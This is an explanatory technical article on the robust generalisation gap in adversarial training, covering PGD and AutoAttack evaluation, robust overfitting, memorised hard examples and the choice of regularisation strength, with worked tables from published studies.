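# The robust generalisation gap in adversarial training: what positive and negative values say about overfitting and over-regularisation

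## Adversarial training, robust accuracy and the gap between training and test

Adversarial training is a method of making machine-learning classifiers harder to fool. It fits a classifier to labelled examples that an attack has altered to cause mistakes, instead of to the original examples. The robust generalisation gap is the finished classifier's accuracy under attack on the training examples minus its accuracy under attack on new ones. Practitioners read a large positive gap as overfitting, and a gap near or below zero as a sign that regularisation has kept the model from fitting its data. Both readings depend on how the two accuracies are measured, which varies from paper to paper.

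### Adversarial examples and the perturbation limit

Most research on the subject uses image classifiers, which are neural networks that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list. These networks can be very accurate on ordinary pictures but get nearly all altered ones wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, trained a small network to recognise handwritten digits. It labelled 99.2% of the test images correctly, but only 6.4% after a simple one-step attack had altered them.

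Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, define adversarial examples relative to an original image that the classifier labels correctly. An adversarial example is any valid image that lies within a fixed distance ε of the original, under a chosen distance measure, and that the classifier labels differently. The definition assumes that such a small change doesn't alter the true label, so researchers keep ε small.

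The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten categories, such as cats and ships. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value between 0 and 255, which makes 3,072 values per image. The adversarial change is usually limited to 8/255, so each value may move up or down by at most 8 levels, about 3% of the full range. All the values may change at once, each in its own direction. This is a limit on the ℓ∞ norm of the change, which is the size of the largest change to any single value.

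Some papers instead limit the ℓ2 norm, the overall length of the change when one treats the image as a list of numbers. Results under the two limits are not comparable. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, trained CIFAR-10 networks under both. At the end of training, the error under attack was 51.4% for an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 and 31.1% for an ℓ2 limit of 128/255.

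Robust accuracy is the share of examples that a classifier still labels correctly after a stated attack within a stated limit. Robust error is 100% minus robust accuracy. Clean accuracy is accuracy on unaltered images.

### The training objective

Mądry and colleagues gave adversarial training the form that most later work uses. Let θ stand for the network's weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for the perturbation added to the image, and L for the loss, a number that grows as the network gives the correct label a lower probability. The goal is

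$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left(\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right)$$

The inner maximum is the highest loss an attacker can cause with a permitted change to an image, and is called the robust loss. The developer solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that keep the average robust loss low over D, the whole population of images that the classifier might face.

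Developers don't have access to the full distribution D, so in practice they replace the average over D with a sum over the training examples, as in Rice and colleagues' objective. The robust generalisation gap exists because of this substitution. Training lowers the robust loss on a finite sample, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that the loss on the rest of the population will also fall.

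Training alternates between the two problems. The software takes a small batch of training images, runs the attack against the current network, and adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered copies. It then discards those copies and makes new ones the next time it uses the same images. Mądry and colleagues justify the weight update with Danskin's theorem, under which the slope of a maximum equals the slope at the point where the maximum occurs. The theorem's conditions do not strictly hold for these networks, and the attack finds only an approximate maximum, but the robust loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

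An attack depends on the network's weights, so the altered training images change whenever the weights change. Robust accuracy on the training set therefore applies only to the weights that were attacked, and measuring it for different weights requires a new attack.

### PGD, AutoAttack and TRADES

The standard way to approximate the inner maximum is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an ℓ∞ limit it works like this:

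1. Start from the original image, usually with a small random change inside the limit.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, which shows for every colour value whether raising it would raise or lower the loss.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull back any value that has strayed more than ε from the original or has left the valid range. This is the projection.
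5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of steps.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

where Π is the projection and sign keeps only the direction of the gradient for each value, not its size. PGD-10 means ten such rounds. With a step of 2/255 and a limit of 8/255, a value that starts at the original and always moves the same way reaches the limit after four rounds. The remaining rounds let the attack reverse some of its choices as the gradient changes.

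More rounds usually make an attack stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against seven rounds of PGD. Its clean accuracy was 87.3%, and its robust test accuracy was 50.0% against seven rounds and 45.8% against twenty. Since the network and test images were the same, a robust accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows which attack was used.

PGD can also fail to find an adversarial example that lies within the limit, so robust accuracy under PGD is an upper bound on the true figure. Croce and Hein identify two causes of failure: the fixed step size and cross-entropy, the loss that PGD normally maximises. When a network gives the correct label a probability very close to 1, the computed gradient of cross-entropy can round to zero, leaving the attack with no direction to follow.

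Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, runs four attacks and counts an image as robust only if all of them fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, and one of these maximises a loss that does not depend on the scale of the network's outputs. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, queries the network without using gradients. Croce and Hein tested the combination on more than 50 published classifiers. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported in all but two cases, and the difference was more than ten percentage points for 13 models. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, but do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

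*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019) introduced TRADES, a variant of adversarial training. TRADES minimises the loss on the unaltered image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on that image and on its worst altered copy. A coefficient on the penalty controls the balance between clean accuracy and robustness.

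### Overfitting, underfitting and regularisation

The terms "overfitting" and "underfitting" come from ordinary supervised learning, where the data isn't adversarially perturbed. A model overfits when it learns peculiarities of its training set, such as chance patterns or wrong labels, and performs worse on unseen data as a result. A model underfits when fitting its training set more closely would improve its performance on unseen data. This can happen when the model is too small or training ends too soon.

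Regularisation is anything that limits how closely a model fits its training set. Rice and colleagues examine several common kinds:

- Weight decay adds a penalty on large weights to the loss.
- Data augmentation crops, flips, masks or blends the training images at random, so that the network rarely sees the same picture twice.
- Early stopping ends training, or goes back to an earlier saved copy of the network, before the fit to the training set is complete.

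Dropout, another common regularisation method, switches off random parts of the network at each training step. Moderate regularisation often improves performance on unseen data. A model is over-regularised when weaker regularisation would raise its robust accuracy on held-out data.

Calling a model underfitted or over-regularised therefore means comparing it with another model that the developer could have trained. The gap compares a single model's performance on the training and test sets, so it can be evidence about a better alternative but does not measure that alternative.

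In ordinary deep learning, large networks often reach zero error on their training set, and their test error commonly keeps falling as training continues. A gap between training and test accuracy is therefore normal even in models that are not considered harmfully overfitted. In adversarial training, however, Rice and colleagues found that robust accuracy on the test set often peaks partway through training and then declines, a pattern they named robust overfitting.

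A developer needs data outside the training set to choose between settings or between saved copies of the network. If the developer uses the test set for this, it no longer gives a fair measure of the chosen model, which may have been picked because it happened to suit those particular images. Developers usually use a validation set instead, a portion of the training data held back from training and used only for such choices. Rice and colleagues held back 1,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and chose the saved copy that did best on them. Its robust test error was 46.9%, only slightly above the 46.7% for the copy that did best on the test set.

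### The gap and its sign

Write $A_{\text{train}}$ for robust accuracy on the training set and $A_{\text{test}}$ for robust accuracy on the test set, both in per cent. The robust generalisation gap, in percentage points, is

$$G = A_{\text{train}} - A_{\text{test}}$$

A classifier with 80% robust accuracy on its training set and 45% on the test set has a gap of 35 percentage points. Because lower loss is better, the gap in robust loss is calculated in the opposite order, as test loss minus training loss. A positive gap therefore always means that the model does worse on unseen data, and a negative gap means that it does better.

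Several papers define the same gap in terms of error or loss. *Fantastic Robustness Measures* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) subtracts robust error on the training set from robust error on the underlying population, for which the test set is a stand-in. Since error is 100% minus accuracy, the result has the same sign as in the formula above. *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* (Wang, Liu and Gao, 2024) does the same subtraction with loss instead of error.

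The accuracy gap and the loss gap need not change together. Accuracy depends only on whether the answer is right, whereas cross-entropy also depends on how confident a wrong answer is. Suppose an attacked test image already receives the wrong label, and the probability of the correct label drops from 0.2 to 0.01. Accuracy stays the same, while the loss on that image rises from 1.6 to 4.6. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) found that the robust test loss of their CIFAR-10 network reached about 4 late in training, worse than random guessing, while robust error rose much less. They add that AutoAttack cannot measure robust loss, because it stops once the network misclassifies the image instead of searching for the highest loss. Measuring the loss gap therefore requires PGD or a similar attack.

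### Equal gaps, unequal models

Rearranging the definition gives an identity:

$$A_{\text{test}} = A_{\text{train}} - G$$

Robust accuracy on the test set, the figure a user cares about, equals robust accuracy on the training set minus the gap, so the gap alone doesn't determine it. A model with 60% on the training set and 55% on the test set has a gap of 5 points, and so does a model with 35% and 30%. If a classifier gives every image the same label, no attack can change its answer. On CIFAR-10, where the ten categories are equally large, it scores 10% on both sets and its gap is exactly zero. Mądry and colleagues ended up with such classifiers when they trained very small networks against PGD.

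*Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares eight training methods on the same type of network and reports both the gap and the test accuracy under PGD-10. Adding the two gives the training accuracy. The CIFAR-10 results for three of the methods, AWP, CFA and HICAT, are enough here. AWP, or adversarial weight perturbation, trains the network to tolerate small harmful changes to its own weights. CFA adjusts training class by class. HICAT, the paper's own method, tries to reduce the network's reliance on misleading backgrounds.

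| Method | Training robust accuracy (sum of the next two columns) | Gap | Test robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWP | 64.70 | 6.90 | 57.80 |
| CFA | 68.23 | 10.36 | 57.87 |
| HICAT | 64.73 | 2.86 | 61.87 |

A smaller gap is an advantage only to the extent that it does not come from lower training accuracy. AWP and CFA have nearly the same test accuracy, although CFA's gap is three and a half points larger, because CFA's training accuracy is higher by about the same amount. AWP and HICAT have equal training accuracy, so the method with the smaller gap has higher test accuracy by the full difference between their gaps.

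The same paper also contains the reverse case, in which two models have nearly equal gaps but different robust accuracy. A VGG-16 network trained with a method called MART has a gap of 3.60 points and a robust test accuracy of 44.27% under AutoAttack. An Inception-V3 network trained with a method called UIAT has a gap of 3.70 points, but its robust test accuracy is 51.23%, about seven points higher. (The gaps were measured with PGD-10 and the accuracies with AutoAttack, so adding them would not give a training accuracy.) Luo and colleagues write that "a smaller gap indicates better robust generalization". This is true if the phrase means closer agreement between training and test accuracy, but in their own figures the model with the slightly smaller gap is the less robust of the two, so the gap is not a reliable way to rank models.

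Wang and colleagues also bound a trained model's excess robust loss, which is how much its robust loss on the population exceeds that of the best possible model. On average over training sets, this excess is at most the sum of the robust generalisation gap and what they call the robust optimisation gap. The robust optimisation gap is the model's robust loss on the training set minus the lowest robust loss that any weights could reach there. Heavy regularisation can shrink the generalisation gap while enlarging the optimisation gap, and someone who measures only the generalisation gap will miss that increase.

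### Three other differences that go by similar names

Papers on adversarial training report several differences between accuracies, and many call them gaps. An invented example helps distinguish them. A developer trains a network adversarially for 100 passes through the data. At the end, its robust accuracy is 80% on the training set and 45% on the test set, and its clean test accuracy is 84%. A copy saved after 55 passes had a robust accuracy of 62% on the training set and 52% on the test set, the highest robust test accuracy of the run. A second network of the same design, trained in the ordinary way, has a clean test accuracy of 95%.

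| Difference | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Robust generalisation gap at the end | 80 − 45 | 35 |
| Best-to-final drop | 52 − 45 | 7 |
| Clean minus robust accuracy | 84 − 45 | 39 |
| Clean accuracy lost to adversarial training | 95 − 84 | 11 |

The best-to-final drop measures robust overfitting by comparing robust accuracy on the same test images at two points in one training run, whereas the gap compares training and test images at a single point. Going back to the copy from pass 55 would bring the drop to zero but leave a gap of 62 − 52 = 10 points. Rice and colleagues label the drop "diff" in their table, where it is 8.2 points for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and in their text they also call it a gap between best and final performance.

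*Robust Alignment* (2026) includes the robust generalisation gap in its definition of robust overfitting, which is a sharp fall in robustness during training that results in a large difference between training and test. *Does Order Matter* (2026) defines the two separately. Poor robust generalisation means low error on the training set with high error on the test set, and robust overfitting means that further training makes the test result worse.

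Clean accuracy minus robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network labels correctly until someone attacks them. Zhang and colleagues call this share the boundary error, since these images lie within ε of the boundary where the network's label changes. They split robust error into clean error plus boundary error, so in the example robust error is 16 + 39 = 55 points. Boundary error involves no training images, so a network could have identical robust accuracy on training and test images, and therefore a robust generalisation gap of zero, and still lose 39 points to an attack.

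The last row compares two networks on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) calculates this difference for models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, and calls it the accuracy gap. The 98 CIFAR-10 models there with a limit of 8/255 average 87.49% clean accuracy, 12.01 points below the best standard model and 7.59 points below standard models of the same or a similar design. Their robust accuracy averages 53.44%, so clean minus robust accuracy is about 34 points. The leaderboard records accuracy only on test images, so a robust generalisation gap can't be calculated from it.

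Like the names, the sign conventions for these gaps vary between papers. Bunzel subtracts the standard model's accuracy from the robust model's, so worse performance by the robust model appears as a negative number, −11 in the example. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, also subtract standard from robust, but they use the loss on clean test data, so worse performance by the robust model appears as a positive number, which they call the cross generalization gap. A reader who mistook Bunzel's −12 for a robust generalisation gap would conclude that the models do better on unseen data than on their training data, which is unrelated to what Bunzel measured.

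Even a single paper can use "gap" in several senses. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) uses it for the difference between standard and robust accuracy, the difference between training and test, and the difference in how many examples standard and robust learning need. *Ignition Phase* (2025) uses "adversarial generalization error" to mean the expected robust loss on unseen data, with nothing subtracted. It is safest to look for the formula or, if there isn't one, to check which two numbers the paper subtracts and in which order.

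Two gaps with the same formula can also differ in where the training figure comes from. A matched gap is measured by running the same attack on the training and test images with one set of saved weights, with training-time augmentation and dropout switched off. A logged gap uses the training figure from the training logs, where augmentation, dropout, changing weights or a weaker attack may have shifted it, sometimes by enough to change the sign of the gap.

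## What a large positive gap shows

A large positive gap indicates harmful overfitting only if the close fit to the training set lowers robust accuracy on new images. Some experiments support this, but in others a closer fit goes together with better robustness on new images.

### Too little data for a robust classifier

Schmidt and colleagues ran PGD training on two image collections and found very different gaps. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network's robust accuracy was around 90% on test images and only a little higher on training images. On CIFAR-10, a large network classified nearly every attacked training image correctly but only 47% of attacked test images, a gap of about 50 points. The same network classified about 87% of unaltered test images correctly, so most of what it had learned carried over to new images when they were not attacked.

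Schmidt and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-10 may have too few images for robust classification, and they proved that such a shortage can occur in an artificial problem with two classes. Each example is a list of d numbers. In one class the numbers scatter around a fixed list of values, each about 1 in size, and in the other class they scatter around the same values with the signs reversed. The scatter σ is large, about $d^{1/4}$, so a single number reveals little about the class, but all d together reveal a lot. One training example is enough to learn a classifier that is 99% accurate on unaltered data. If an attacker may move every number by up to ε, however, any learning method will do about as badly as guessing when the number of training examples n satisfies

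$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d}$$

where c is a constant.

A simple linear classifier shows where the √d comes from. It multiplies each number in an example by a weight and adds up the results. The weights are the average of the training examples, with signs flipped for the second class, so each weight equals the true value plus an error of about σ/√n. On a new example, the true values add about d to the total in favour of the right class, while the errors mostly cancel. An attacker can stop the errors cancelling by shifting each number by ε in the direction opposite to its weight's sign, which subtracts ε times the sum of the weights' absolute values. When n is small, the errors make up most of that sum, so the attacker removes about εdσ/√n. The classifier still classifies the example correctly only if d is larger than this, which requires n to exceed ε²σ², or about ε²√d.

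A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so √d is about 55. Photographs do not follow this distribution, so the figure is not an estimate of how much data CIFAR-10 lacks. But the theorem covers every learning method, including those that use regularisation, so in a problem of this kind no amount of regularisation would make a classifier robust if it were trained on too few examples.

The size of the gap also depends on the kind of data. In a second artificial problem, every number is either −1 or +1. Rounding each number to the nearer of the two undoes any attack that changes each number by less than 1, so a single example is again enough. MNIST images are similar because nearly all their pixels are black or white. When Schmidt and colleagues added a rounding layer to an MNIST network, it needed significantly fewer training images to become robust, but a similar layer made no significant difference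 on CIFAR-10.

Random or mistaken labels can force a gap as well. *Does Order Matter* proves this for predictors whose output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. Let v be the part of the squared error that no predictor can avoid on new data, because the labels are partly random, and let $\hat{R}$ be the predictor's squared error on its unaltered training examples. With a perturbation limit ρ, the gap in robust loss satisfies

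$$\text{gap} \ge v - \left(\sqrt{\hat{R}} + L\rho\right)^2$$

If v is 0.25, $\hat{R}$ is 0.04 and Lρ is 0.1, the gap is at least 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. A sufficiently smooth predictor that fits its training labels more closely than the noise level must therefore have a positive gap. The inequality does not show whether a looser fit would have given a lower robust loss on new data.

A near-perfect fit can be harmless. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) analyses a two-layer version of the vision transformer, a type of image network. It shows that adversarial training can bring the robust training loss close to zero while robust test error stays small. This is only guaranteed under certain conditions on the perturbation limit and on the strength of the signal relative to the noise. The proof concerns a very small network, so it shows that harmless overfitting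 is possible but not that it is common.

### Robust overfitting

Measuring the gap only at the end of training does not show whether the network was more robust earlier. Rice and colleagues therefore tracked robust error on the training and test sets throughout training. They repeated Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 experiment with a Wide ResNet, an image network with unusually wide layers, and trained it against PGD-10 for 200 passes through the data. They divided the learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, by ten after passes 100 and 150.

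Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning rate cut and then climbed to 51.4% by the end of training, while robust training error kept falling. Clean test error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% over the same period, so a developer who watched only clean accuracy would have seen a slight improvement.

The same thing happened on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (like CIFAR-10 but with 100 categories) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 categories). The figures below are for ℓ∞ limits.

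| Dataset | Limit | Lowest robust test error (%) | Final robust test error (%) | Best-to-final drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 |

The ImageNet figure is the least certain because Rice and colleagues continued training a model that others had released, and its error swung widely from one epoch to the next. With ℓ2 limits, robust accuracy dropped by only 1.2 points on SVHN and 2.7 on CIFAR-10. Robust overfitting also occurred with TRADES, whose robust test error on CIFAR-10 rose from 45.0% to 50.6%, and with smoother learning-rate schedules, which had a worse best result.

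The identity $A_{\text{test}} = A_{\text{train}} - G$ shows when a growing gap does harm. Between any two saved copies, or any two networks,

$$\Delta A_{\text{test}} = \Delta A_{\text{train}} - \Delta G$$

where Δ means the change from one to the other. Robust test accuracy falls only if the gap grows by more than training accuracy rises. In the CIFAR-10 run it fell by 8.2 points, so the gap must have grown by 8.2 points more than training accuracy did.

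Early stopping recovered nearly all of the lost robustness, because the error on the images that Rice and colleagues held back closely followed the test error throughout training. It helped as much as switching to TRADES, a newer training method. With the same network design and 20-step attack, ordinary PGD training with early stopping reached 42.3% robust test error, while Zhang and colleagues had reported 43.4% for TRADES.

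### Wider networks overfit and are still more robust

Longer training and wider networks both allow a closer fit to the training set. If a closer fit were harmful in itself, both should reduce robustness on new images. Rice and colleagues tested this by training Wide ResNets of the same depth but different widths on CIFAR-10, with a fixed training schedule.

| Width factor | Lowest robust test error (%) | Final robust test error (%) | Best-to-final drop (points) |
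|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 |
| 20 | 41.8 | 48.8 | 7.0 |

The network with width factor 20 was the largest that the available hardware could train. It overfitted, losing 7.0 points between its best copy and its last. But its best copy was 1.4 points more robust than the narrower network's best, and its last copy was 2.6 points more robust than the narrower network's last. By the identity above, the change in final training accuracy from widening was 2.6 points higher than the change in the final gap, whether the gap grew or shrank.

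Robust overfitting appeared at every width. As the networks grew, the final error fell, rose and fell again, a pattern called double descent, and it kept falling beyond a width factor of 5. Switching to width 10 in response to the 7-point drop at width 20 would have produced a less robust classifier, even though using a smaller network is a classic remedy for overfitting. Stopping training earlier would have helped at either width.

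### Memorised hard examples

One explanation for robust overfitting is that, late in training, a network memorises images it cannot learn any other way. A network has memorised an image if it classifies the image correctly only because the image was in its training set.

Large networks have ample capacity to memorise their training data. In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, which left no general rule to learn. TRADES still reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on those images. PGD training failed to converge, which they attribute to unstable gradients rather than a lack of capacity. When they randomised only some of the labels, the gap grew steadily with the share of random labels until training broke down. In that experiment, a larger gap did reflect more memorisation, because the researchers controlled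 how much there was to memorise.

With real labels, some images are much harder than others. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, ranked training images by their average loss under attack over the whole training run. Some of the hardest were ambiguous or had the wrong label. They then trained 18-layer networks on just 10,000 CIFAR-10 images with a limit of 8/255, taking equal numbers from each category:

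- With the 10,000 easiest images, robust test error did not rise late in training.
- With 10,000 random images, it did.
- With the 10,000 hardest, the overfitting was more severe still and PGD training failed to produce a robust network. Ordinary training on hard images, without attacks, still gave a usable classifier.

Liu and colleagues also trained on the full set and tracked the loss on groups of images of different difficulty. The loss fell first on the easiest group. Late in training it fell fastest on the hardest groups, and robust test error rose over the same period. The timing fits the explanation but can't establish it, because anything else that changes late in training would also coincide with the rise. The experiment with subsets is better evidence because the experimenters chose which images the network saw.

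Their proposed mechanism is that fitting hard images under attack makes a network's output change more abruptly as its input changes, which makes the network easier to attack. They computed upper bounds on how fast the output can change. With the usual limit of 8/255, the bound was about 39 times as high for the network trained on the hardest images as for the one trained on the easiest. The true rates are unknown because computing them exactly is infeasible for networks of this size.

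In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested the explanation directly by removing 10,000 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They measured an image's difficulty by how often networks misclassify it during training.

| Images removed | Clean test accuracy (%) | Robust test accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.19 | 51.80 |
| 10,000 easiest | 87.27 | 49.71 |
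| 10,000 hardest | 84.70 | 53.36 |

Training on less data normally reduces robustness, and removing the easiest images did lower robust accuracy, by 2.1 points. Removing the hardest images raised it by 1.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.5 points. The robustness gain was smaller with smaller perturbation limits, so it seems to come from the attack rather than from these images being poor training data in general.

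Lee and colleagues also tested whether networks memorise such images. A network trained on all 50,000 images reached up to 100% robust accuracy on the 5,000 hardest, but one trained without those 5,000 scored 0% on them. Networks kept a substantial robust accuracy on the 5,000 easiest images even when they had never seen them. The selection explains part of this contrast, because the researchers picked images that networks get wrong for much of training. Even so, a score of 0% means that nothing the network learned from the other 45,000 images helped it classify these correctly under attack.

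The 5,000 hardest images are a tenth of the training set, so memorising all of them adds up to 10 points to robust training accuracy, and the same amount to the gap if robust test accuracy does not change. Lee and colleagues found that giving these images random labels left robust test accuracy about where it was, while doing the same to the 5,000 easiest images lowered it. A sizeable part of a gap can therefore come from images whose labels have little effect on robust test accuracy.

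Hard images can still be useful. The gain from removing them shrank once Lee and colleagues removed more than about 20% of the training set, and the best cut-off varied with the perturbation limit. When Liu and colleagues started with the easiest images and added progressively harder ones, the additions improved robustness, but only with early stopping. The harm seems to come more from how long and how closely the network fits hard images than from their presence in the training set.

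### Features that several classes share

A different explanation is that the network stops using certain features. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, distinguish features that belong to one category from cross-class features, which several categories share. For example, both cars and trucks have wheels. Detecting a wheel doesn't distinguish a car from a truck, but it helps to rule out the other eight CIFAR-10 categories.

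In standard training, the correct label gets a target probability of 100% and every other label gets zero. A wheel in a picture of a car raises the network's score for "truck" as well as for "car", so relying on wheels leaves some loss. Early in training this hardly matters, because the loss is high and wheels help to reduce it. Later, according to Wei and colleagues, the network can lower its training loss further only by relying less on wheels and more on features that only cars have. The network then has less evidence for the correct label when it classifies new images under attack.

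Wei and colleagues calculated how much each internal feature contributes to the score for the correct category on attacked test images. They averaged these contributions within each category, compared every pair of categories, and added up the positive similarities. A high total means the network relies heavily on shared features.

| Training limit | Measure | Pass 10 | Best copy | Last copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
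| 8/255 | Shared-feature score | 16.7 | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 8/255 | Robust test accuracy (%) | 36.9 | 47.8 | 42.5 |
| 12/255 | Shared-feature score | 15.6 | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 12/255 | Robust test accuracy (%) | 29.8 | 38.7 | 34.1 |
| 16/255 | Shared-feature score | 14.4 | 17.5 | 8.4 |
| 16/255 | Robust test accuracy (%) | 23.8 | 31.3 | 28.1 |

At every limit, the score rises up to the best copy and then falls below its starting level. But the last copy is always more robust than the copy from pass 10, despite its much lower score. So the score cannot be the only thing that determines robustness, and the fact that the score and accuracy fall together does not show that one caused the other.

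Wei and colleagues also plotted training and test robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for limits of 2, 4, 6 and 8/255. Robust overfitting was mild at 2/255 and more severe at the larger limits. Similarly, the shared-feature score did not differ significantly between the best and last copies at 2/255, but the difference grew as the limit rose. Training accuracy kept rising even at 2/255, so the gap could go on widening there with little loss of test accuracy.

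### Where the explanations agree and conflict

In both accounts, the network first learns things that carry over to new images, and later reduces its training loss in ways that do not. Soft labels, which leave some probability for other categories, should help under either account, so their success does not favour one over the other. Lee and colleagues propose softening the labels of harder images more, to discourage memorisation. Wei and colleagues found that training on another network's outputs, which act as soft labels, largely preserved the shared-feature score and reduced robust overfitting.

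The two explanations differ on whether particular images cause the problem. If memorising hard images is the cause, removing those images should prevent most of the damage. If the cause is the pressure that all-or-nothing labels put on shared features, it would also act on easy pictures of cars and trucks. Wei and colleagues accept that networks memorise images too, so both processes may be at work. One test would be to remove the hardest images and see whether the shared-feature score still falls.

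Liu and colleagues' theory links larger perturbation limits to more severe overfitting, whereas Wei and colleagues argue that at very large limits the network learns fewer shared features to begin with and so has fewer to lose. In their table, the best-to-final drop shrinks from 5.3 points at 8/255 to 3.2 at 16/255. But the best accuracy is also lower at 16/255, and the drop is a nearly constant share of it, at 11% for 8/255, 12% for 12/255 and 10% for 16/255, so these figures don't settle which account is right.

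In *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022) attribute robust overfitting to images with a small loss. They trained an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and left out images according to their current loss under attack. Robust overfitting stopped when they left out images with a small loss, but not when they left out those with a large loss. This seems to contradict the idea that hard images cause robust overfitting.

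Part of the disagreement may come from the definitions. Liu and colleagues average an image's loss over the whole run, while Yu and colleagues use its current loss. If an image is hard for 100 passes and the network then memorises it, it counts as hard on the first definition and as small-loss on the second. Yu and colleagues found that most of the damage came from images whose loss had become small only after the learning-rate cut, as one would expect if many of them were newly memorised. They instead interpret this as a sign that, as the network becomes more robust, the attacks on some images become too weak to teach it anything useful. The definitions also do not explain why leaving out large-loss images failed to help, since many hard images should have been among them.

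### Text classifiers

Most of this evidence comes from small photographs. Zhu and Rao (2023), in *Exploring Robust Overfitting for Pre-trained Language Models*, looked for the same effect in text. They adversarially trained BERT, a pretrained language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They measured robustness with PGD rather than word-swapping attacks, because those attacks combine many strategies and results for one may not hold for another.

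When text models were trained with three adversarial training methods, robust training loss fell to about zero within a few passes, while robust test loss rose from the beginning. They overfitted sooner than image networks, which usually improve on the test set for many passes before they get worse. Zhu and Rao suggest that the text models are so large that they memorise the altered training examples almost at once. They also attacked the training set again with more steps than the ten used in training, and robust accuracy fell sharply. The memorisation was partly specific to the strength of the attack, so the size of the gap would have depended on the number of steps.

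The main evidence here is a rising loss, but loss can rise without a matching fall in accuracy. In the same study, very heavy dropout made the robust test loss fall during training, but robust accuracy stayed lower than with light dropout.

### From a gap to a decision about regularisation

A positive matched gap means that a saved network withstands the stated attack more often on its training images than on unseen ones. To find out whether further training has also made the network less robust, a developer needs its robust accuracy on validation images at several points in the run. If that accuracy has fallen, going back to an earlier copy of the network will recover most of the loss.

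A positive gap does not show that more regularisation would help. On CIFAR-10, where robust overfitting was severe, Rice and colleagues found that training to the end with weight decay, cutout (masking a patch of each image) or mixup (blending pairs of images), each at its best setting, did no better than early stopping alone. The only way to know whether stronger regularisation will help a particular network is to train it with and without the added regularisation and compare robust accuracy on the same held-out images.

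## How stronger regularisation shrinks the gap, and when it is too strong

For a given network, the gap usually shrinks as regularisation gets stronger. Robust test accuracy tends to rise at first and then fall, but the gap keeps shrinking after accuracy peaks. A small gap can therefore belong to a well-regularised network or an over-regularised one.

### Over-regularisation as a comparison between settings

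Let λ be the strength of one kind of regularisation, such as the coefficient on a weight penalty, with everything else about training held fixed. Let a(λ) be the trained network's robust training accuracy, t(λ) its robust test accuracy, and g(λ) = a(λ) − t(λ) the gap between them. A setting is over-regularised if some smaller λ gives a higher t.

Test accuracy equals training accuracy minus the gap, so stronger regularisation improves test accuracy only while it shrinks the gap by more than it lowers training accuracy.

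The same identity shows why the best setting generally has a positive gap. Suppose training accuracy a, test accuracy t and the gap g change smoothly with λ, and t peaks at an intermediate strength λ*. The slope of t is zero at λ*, so g and a have the same slope there. Regularisation normally lowers training accuracy, so both slopes are negative, and slightly stronger regularisation would shrink the gap further. If regularisation never pushes the gap below zero, the gap at λ* must therefore be positive. The argument fails when regularisation does not lower training accuracy at λ*, and it does not predict how large the best gap should be.

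An invented sweep of four strengths shows the pattern. All figures are percentages or percentage points.

| Regularisation | Training robust accuracy | Test robust accuracy | Gap | Change in test accuracy from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95 | 48 | 47 | |
| Light | 70 | 54 | 16 | +6 |
| Medium | 55 | 51 | 4 | −3 |
| Heavy | 40 | 39.5 | 0.5 | −11.5 |

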